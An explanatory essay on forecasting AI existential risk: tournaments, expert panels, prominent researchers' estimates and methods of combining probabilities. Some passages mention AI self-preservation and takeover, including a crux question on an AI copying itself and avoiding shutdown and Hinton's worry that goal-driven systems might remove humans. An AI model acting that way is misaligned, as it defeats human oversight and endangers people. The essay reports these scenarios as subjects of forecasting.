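The case for generalist forecasters comes from Tetlock's research. Over about two decades from the 1980s, he collected political forecasts from 284 experts, who on average did little better than guessing and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Between 2011 and 2015 he co-led a team of volunteers in a tournament funded by the US intelligence services. The best 2% or so, whom he called superforecasters, mostly stayed accurate from one year to the next. But the tournament's questions usually resolved within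 a year, so the same skill may not carry over to forecasts about the year 2100. In the earlier study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

In 2022 Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had moved the other much after four months of discussion.

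Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions too far in the future for them to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is a fair criticism of those participants, but it does not explain why the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade.

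A follow-up in 2023 tested whether more time and closer contact would reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. It chose them because they disagreed, so neither group represents its profession. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Splitting the difference would have taken both to about 12.5%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited a development outside the project, the growing attention to AI risk from politicians and the public.

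Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, but they disagreed about what would follow, and when. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, not far from the concerned group's 40%.

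The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The organisers think this is mostly because a change of mind by people you trust suggests that they have learned something. That is a sensible reason to follow them, but doing so also makes the opinions within each group less independent.

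### The forecasts that came due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
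| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were unrelated, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved, so the evidence is much weaker than that, and perhaps little stronger than a single question would give.

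Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the superforecasters generally expected less change, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on other topics. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture than there was, and the experts' forecast was further off.

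The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. So far, then, these results give Nadia and Oscar no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%. But the scoring used 38 questions, only a few of them about AI, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship.

### Past trends and the outside view

Two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The choice of questions helped the algorithms, because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

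This seems to favor the outside view, a term people use for several different methods. The original method bases a forecast on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked on a school curriculum with a team that expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that around 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Extending a trend line is a different method, because it uses the past record of the thing being forecast and needs no comparison cases. Some people also use the term for deferring to expert opinion or distrusting long chains of argument. These methods can support opposite conclusions about AI, so it helps to say which one you mean.

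Choosing a reference class for AI is hard because several are plausible. The sceptics in the follow-up study started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within a century very unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents as humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the world. Both are outside views in Kahneman's sense, and they explain much of the gap between 0.12% and 20%. No track record shows which comparison is better, so Nadia and Oscar have to argue about how AI resembles each case, which is inside-view reasoning.

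Forecasting from past trends also requires choices, even though it seems more objective. Benjamin Todd has written for years about when human-level AI will arrive. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he scored his own forecasts and other people's. He found that AI progress had sped up in 2024. In early 2025, he could not tell whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend, so he often picked a figure halfway between the two, which turned out to be too slow.

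His other mistake was to extrapolate linearly. If a score on a hard test rises from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, the next scores are 8% and 16%, and the curve flattens as it nears the top. The natural linear extrapolation gives only 6% and 8%.

How well past trends predict also depends on what you measure. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has had no large effect so far on economic output or employment. Someone who extended those trends would have been about right about the economy but badly wrong about what AI systems can do.

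### The record from 2025 to late 2026

AI Digest, which explains AI developments to the public, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. The respondents were not a representative sample. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the respondents' median forecasts for technical tests were mostly accurate. They predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They were worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. They expected the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern about technology.

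The enthusiasts did not exaggerate how fast AI would improve in 2025. But this doesn't show that they are right about the longer term, since respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted that year's progress about as well as those who expected it sooner.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, asks more than 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters new questions roughly every month. Its members have tended to underestimate AI progress. In August 2025, Todd, a panel member, predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert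 would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR measured a model at just over three hours.

That survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that outperforms nearly all human professionals on most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the experts' median would probably fall in the later 2050s.

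The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033, 17 years earlier than LEAP's. The difference in wording can't easily explain that gap, because their definition covered more than 90% of all jobs, including physical ones, and was harder to meet than LEAP's in that respect. Wording matters more on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Its main AGI question requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a model car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date however good AI became at office work. The median forecast on that question was about 50 years away in 2020, but by the end of 2024 it was 2031.

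Events have brought the groups on the panel closer together, which months of argument in the tournament failed to do. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, and the gap between them roughly halved. But the question was about how much AI will matter, and a person can expect an enormous impact without expecting a catastrophe.

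In the next round, panellists estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put this at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Nadia and Oscar could use these figures without adopting the panel's view of how fast AI is moving. Somebody who gives rapid progress a 25% chance would arrive at 4%, and somebody who gives it 75% at 8%, ignoring the scenarios in between. If the panel has underestimated the pace of progress, its members' own estimates imply that they should be more worried than they are.

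Mathematics is the clearest test of that. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million reward. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem of that kind. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert said 60% by 2040, while a quarter said 30% or less and another quarter said at least 81%.

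In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model, Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians ran the proof, 17 million lines of computer code, through several checking programs and confirmed every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes a post by Yudkowsky pointing out that a week before the release, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035.

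The researchers were wrong by 28 years. The panel's error is harder to measure, because an early success is consistent with its forecast of a 60% chance by 2040. But if the chance is the same every year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year, and success came in roughly the first year. Todd did no better, giving a 7% chance of success by the end of 2027.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The ranking covers 18 months of unusually fast progress, which makes the most optimistic forecasters look better than they otherwise would. The ranking is still good evidence that superforecasters deserve no special deference on the pace of AI.

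### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are now also among the forecasters people might defer to. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own test. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how people would have done on newer questions. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's current price. None of the 527 forecasters on the test has clearly beaten that price, and a system can score well by staying close to it.

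Metaculus compares people and bots on the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. The forecaster de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

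If Nadia would defer to a superforecaster about next year's elections, she now has about as much reason to defer to the best AI systems. On AI risk, these systems have the same weakness as superforecasters, which is that their track record covers questions that resolve within months. They have also learned from what people write, including forecasts about AI. A system that gave a 5% chance of extinction might be repeating the surveys, so Nadia should not count its estimate as another independent opinion.

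## Deferring to prominent individuals and combining many opinions

Most people learn what experts think about AI from a few famous scientists, not from surveys or forecasting panels. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are among the best known. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. They disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity.

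### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was not an unreasonable guess at the chance of human extinction from AI. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, but that 1% would be a silly answer (凤凰网, 2026). He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away and now thinks it may be ten years or less. One of his reasons is that a system pursuing a goal people gave it might adopt subgoals that lead it to get rid of humans (Ma, 2026).

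In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. That October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that he had become much more optimistic because of LawZero's research.

LeCun thinks fears of extinction are misplaced. He expects large language models to fall well short of human intelligence. He believes engineers can design later systems to pursue only the objectives people set, within fixed limits. In August 2025 he proposed two such limits, submission to humans and empathy. He left Meta around the end of that year to start a company that builds a different kind of AI.

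Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all know how neural networks learn, yet they disagree, so that knowledge alone evidently does not settle the question. The two-to-one vote adds little, because LeCun once worked under Hinton and at the same laboratory as Bengio, and the three have heard one another's arguments for decades. Three other eminent researchers might well have split the other way.

An outsider can learn more from their changes of mind. Hinton and Bengio spent their careers building this technology and became publicly alarmed about it in 2023, though they had good reason to prefer a happier conclusion. This is evidence that the arguments can persuade people who know the subject and don't want to believe them, but repeating their views in interviews adds no further evidence. LeCun has not changed his mind about the danger, but one of his predictions about language models failed. In January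 2022 he said that no system trained on text alone would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. This is evidence against his judgment of what language models can learn, but much weaker evidence against his view that engineers can control later AI systems.

Each of them also has interests. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. LawZero depends on donors who worry about AI, while LeCun's company will find it easier to raise money if investors believe that language models have reached their limits. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, has a larger stake than any of them. Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that Huang called predictions of doom "hurtful" and complained that Hinton's number is based on neither science nor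 research.

Huang's interest is a reason to give his opinion less weight, but his complaint is partly right. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, according to a second 凤凰网 report (2026). He said he wanted people to see that the risk is serious, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. Nadia should therefore not treat his 10% as a measurement. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is also hard to see how Hinton can rule out 1%.

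### Experts outside their field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, describes experts who judge questions in a field where they lack competence. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this claim and found that it was wrong.

Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions require evidence or skills from several fields, and he calls these hybridized. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in only one of these fields who answers confidently is trespassing, often without noticing.

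Trespassers can defend themselves in three ways, and Ballantyne thinks all three usually fail:

- They can say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but outsiders are poor judges of that.
- They can say that their own evidence settles the matter, but then it is odd that the debate continues.
- They can say that their skills carry over. This does happen. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys shot at a target under water, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the depth changed. But skills often fail to carry over between fields, and people who fail at this may not realise it. They may also still lack the other field's evidence.

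Deferring to experts on AI risk is hard because no field covers the whole question, so every expert has to make judgments outside their own field. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work, but economists know more about how fast firms adopt new technology, security specialists know more about what an attacker could do with it, and forecasters know more about how often dramatic predictions come true.

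Hinton has made this kind of mistake before. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than radiologists at reading scans within five years. He was an authority on image recognition. But the need for radiologists also depends on regulation, legal liability and the other work they do, and hospitals still train them.

Ballantyne recommends that experts either learn the other fields or stop giving confident answers to the whole question. They can still make conditional claims within their own field. Hinton could say that if companies use present methods to build agents much more capable than people, nobody knows how to control them, and leave others to estimate how likely companies are to build them. This is good advice for experts, but Nadia and Oscar can't use it to decide what probability to assign to catastrophe. If Oscar became less sure of his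 2%, he would probably have to raise it, so becoming less confident is not the same as lowering your probability.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but that they must also know how and to whom to defer. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never considers the benefits of trespassing, or who decides which questions belong to which field. Both points apply to AI risk, which people from outside machine learning raised decades before most researchers in the field took an interest.

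### Yudkowsky's track record

Yudkowsky was one of those outsiders, and by 2022 he was writing as if AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. The researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, worried that newcomers were adopting this view because of who held it. Garfinkel's own estimate was in the low to middle single digits. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. His main evidence was a series of predictions:

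- In the late 1990s, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he expected a small team with little computing power to find a few deep insights and build a system that would rapidly improve itself. Hanson thought computing power and data mattered more, and progress since then has depended heavily on both.
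- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had large gaps.

Garfinkel also criticised him for relying on certain theorems about rational choice, and for never publicly taking this record into account.

Only the first two predictions have clearly failed. The fourth is an error only if you share Garfinkel's opinion of the arguments, which is part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. Garfinkel also says that he picked examples that looked bad, so they show that Yudkowsky has made bold mistakes, but not how often he makes them compared with other people. Some readers replied that Hanson had come out of the same debate worse.

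Richard Ngo objected most strongly, arguing that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone doing original work in a new field, and that more cautious researchers have clean records mainly because they made no large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but he thought deference is most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been exceptionally good at finding such ideas.

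Ngo would correct for the overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's outlook substantial weight. If you halve a 99% estimate, give the result 30% of your total weight, and give the other 70% to people who say 5%, you get about 18%. If you instead keep the 99% but count Yudkowsky as one of ten equals, with the other nine at 5%, you get about 14%, so the two policies differ less than you might expect from the argument over them.

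Rohin Shah replied that the exact probability can still matter a lot to anyone with money to spend. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be worth, because there would almost certainly be no one left to benefit. If the probability is below 50%, preventing the pandemic keeps more than half its value.

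Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to support his main conclusion, and said he might drop the example about rational choice. He still thought Yudkowsky tended towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also pointed out that the first person to take an idea seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, since they may have been early because they are too easily convinced.

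Both men have a point. Yudkowsky's record gives Nadia good reason to read his arguments, but not to adopt his probability estimate.

### When to build your own model

Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, discusses how much of the argument you need to work out yourself. Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, was first persuaded by the simple argument that superintelligence would matter enormously and nobody knows what goal to give it, so the problem deserves research. He later noticed that this argument relied on hidden assumptions, such as that researchers could do useful work before knowing what kind of technology would produce such a system. He still thinks the conclusion was right, but his original argument was only a sketch of a proof.

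His remedy comes from Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who has not yet proved a step can write "sorry", and Lean will accept the step and check the rest. Shlegeris wants people to mark the unproved steps in their own arguments in the same way. He thinks it is fine to believe a step because the philosopher Nick Bostrom believes it, as long as you know that this is your reason.

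Nadia's 40% might come from three steps. She gives a 90% chance that AI far more capable than people arrives this century, a 60% chance that its developers then fail to control it, and a 75% chance that such a failure ends in catastrophe. These multiply to about 40%. If she worked out the second step herself but took the third from Hinton, she should write "sorry" beside the third to mark that she hasn't worked it out herself. Security specialists could then change her mind about that step, but another interview with Hinton should not.

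Shlegeris thinks people should often defer to those who have thought about a question for longer, especially when they are short of time or their job doesn't require a view of their own. He doesn't want anyone to feel foolish for trusting others. But people who only defer never practise thinking for themselves, and may never learn the arguments that convinced the experts. He suspected that students in the effective altruism groups of 2020 were less sceptical than he and his friends had been in 2015. Ngo added that when a community is systematically wrong, its most experienced members will tend to have the worst opinions, and nobody in it will notice.

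Researchers have the strongest reason to build their own models. A commenter in *Dangers of deference* advises people who hope to make new discoveries to be especially wary of deferring in their planned speciality, because they could miss a flaw that everyone else has accepted.

### Why people should report two numbers

Deference also makes it harder to use other people's opinions. In Lewis's example of the oak tree, Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. A third person, Charlie, also has a credence of 0.4. These are their independent impressions, meaning what each would believe from the arguments alone, and their average is 0.53. If Beatrice has already talked to Adam and reports an updated credence of 0.6, the average rises to 0.6, because Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times and Beatrice's only half.

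The distortion can last indefinitely. Charlie reports 0.6. A fourth person whose own impression is 0.4 hears 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, averages them with 0.4, and also arrives at 0.6, as does everyone who follows. After 100 people, 99 of whom would have said 0.4 from the arguments alone, the apparent consensus is 0.6, even though their independent impressions average just over 0.4.

Lewis therefore advises people to keep two probabilities. Beatrice can say that her own impression is 40% that the tree is an oak, but that all things considered she believes 60%. Other people should use the first number when they combine opinions, and she should use the second when she has to act. The second is a better guide for her because it already takes Adam's opinion into account, but for the same reason, averaging it with Adam's would count his opinion twice.

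In a 2024 discussion with METR, Hinton said that his own estimate of the risk from AI was above 50%, but that he usually gave a lower figure because other people thought the risk was smaller. Anyone who averages his usual 10% to 20% with the estimates of more optimistic researchers such as LeCun is probably counting the optimists twice.

People may adjust their public figures for other reasons. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully with the press to sound reasonable, but express fear in private. This is one person's account, but if he is right, averages of public statements by people in the industry understate how worried they are.

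Keeping two numbers also preserves the independent thinking that a community loses when everyone defers. A researcher can spend years on an unpopular theory while admitting that it is probably mistaken. In economics, Scott Sumner argues for his own theories but says that if he were made dictator, he should follow the consensus view.

### Three ways to combine probabilities

Once you have people's independent impressions, you need a rule for combining them. Suppose three people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 50%.

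The arithmetic mean adds the *n* probabilities and divides by *n*:

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n* = (0.1% + 5% + 50%) / 3 = 18.4%

The median is the middle value, 5%. With an even number of people, it is the average of the two middle values.

The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). Here the odds are about 0.001, 0.053 and 1. You multiply them, take the *n*th root and turn the result back into a probability:

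*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) = 0.0375, and *O* / (1 + *O*) = 3.6%

The highest answer is five times the lowest, although the opinions are the same. The rules also respond differently when one person takes a more extreme view:

| Three credences | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 50% | 18.4% | 5% | 3.6% |
| 0.0001%, 5%, 50% | 18.3% | 5% | 0.4% |
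| 0.1%, 5%, 99% | 34.7% | 5% | 14.8% |

The arithmetic mean is right if you think exactly one of the three people understands the problem and you have no idea which. There is then a one in three chance that the true risk is 50%, and most of the mean comes from that possibility. But the mean barely changes if one of the others says one in a million instead of one in a thousand.

The median works well for surveys because a few careless or extreme answers cannot move it far. For the same reason, it does not reflect how far the answers at either end are from the middle one.

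An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether you combine opinions before or after everyone updates on new evidence. Suppose everyone learns something that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise, which doubles everyone's odds. The geometric mean is 7.0% in either order, while the arithmetic mean is 31% if you combine the opinions before the update and 25% if you combine them afterwards. But one very confident person can dominate the geometric mean. If anyone says exactly zero and nobody says 100%, the result is zero.

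The equal weight view does not specify which of these rules to use. Splitting the difference between Nadia's 40% and Oscar's 2% gives 21% by the arithmetic mean but about 10% by the geometric mean of odds. The arithmetic mean is easier to justify if they disagree because they have rival pictures of the world, with one reasoning from the slow pace of ordinary change and the other from the extinction of large mammals. The geometric mean is a reasonable choice if both interpreted the same evidence with some random error.

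No rule for combining opinions protects against shared sources. Suppose two more people join the original three, and both say 50% because they read the same book as the person who already said 50%. The arithmetic mean rises to 31% and the geometric mean of odds to 12%. The median, which seemed the safest of the three rules, jumps from 5% to 50%. Combining the three readers' opinions into one first would be better, but that requires knowing who learned what from whom, and people who run surveys rarely ask about this.

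### Evidence and ignorance

Combining probabilities also hides how much each person knows. Andrew Lohn argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2026) that a single probability is the wrong tool when most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You could reasonably estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3, its share of the sides you have seen. The Belief in a star is 1/6, because you know that one side has a star, and the Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

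He suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. A probability of 25% could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, from someone who thinks they know everything relevant. It could also stand for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, from someone who knows almost nothing but thinks the little evidence available is three to one against a catastrophe. Hinton's 10%, which he says nobody knows how to estimate, is closer to the second case.

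This would help Nadia decide how far to defer, since Oscar's 2% should move her much less if it reflects 95% ignorance than if he had strong evidence that AI is safe. It would help less with policy decisions. The second expert's Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, and a government deciding how much to spend on safety can do very little with such a wide range. It would still have to settle on something like a probability. More practically, Lohn suggests that whenever policymakers hear an estimate, they also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

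### Planning for a range of dates

People can plan for the whole range of opinion on AI timelines. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should leave everyone with a wide spread of dates for transformative AI. He uses the term to mean AI that doubles the rate of technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median date is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

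Forecasters with short timelines also consider a wide range of dates possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years.

Ord suggests mixing the experts' whole distributions, which means taking the arithmetic mean of their probabilities for each year. Averaging their median dates would lose important information. If one expert expects AGI around 2030 and another around 2045, the average is 2037 or 2038, a date that neither may think especially likely. A plan for that date would come too late if the first expert is right and too early if the second is.

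Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever date within the range suits them, and against waiting until the uncertainty clears up, since by then it will be too late to do much. He wants governments to prepare more for early arrival. He thinks people already working on AI safety may prepare too little for late arrival, because they neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or writing a book. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

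That figure depends on Ord's timeline, and he wrote before the mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026, which came much sooner than most forecasters expected. Someone who now puts the chance at 50% should expect the same book to keep only half its value, though writing it could still be their best option.
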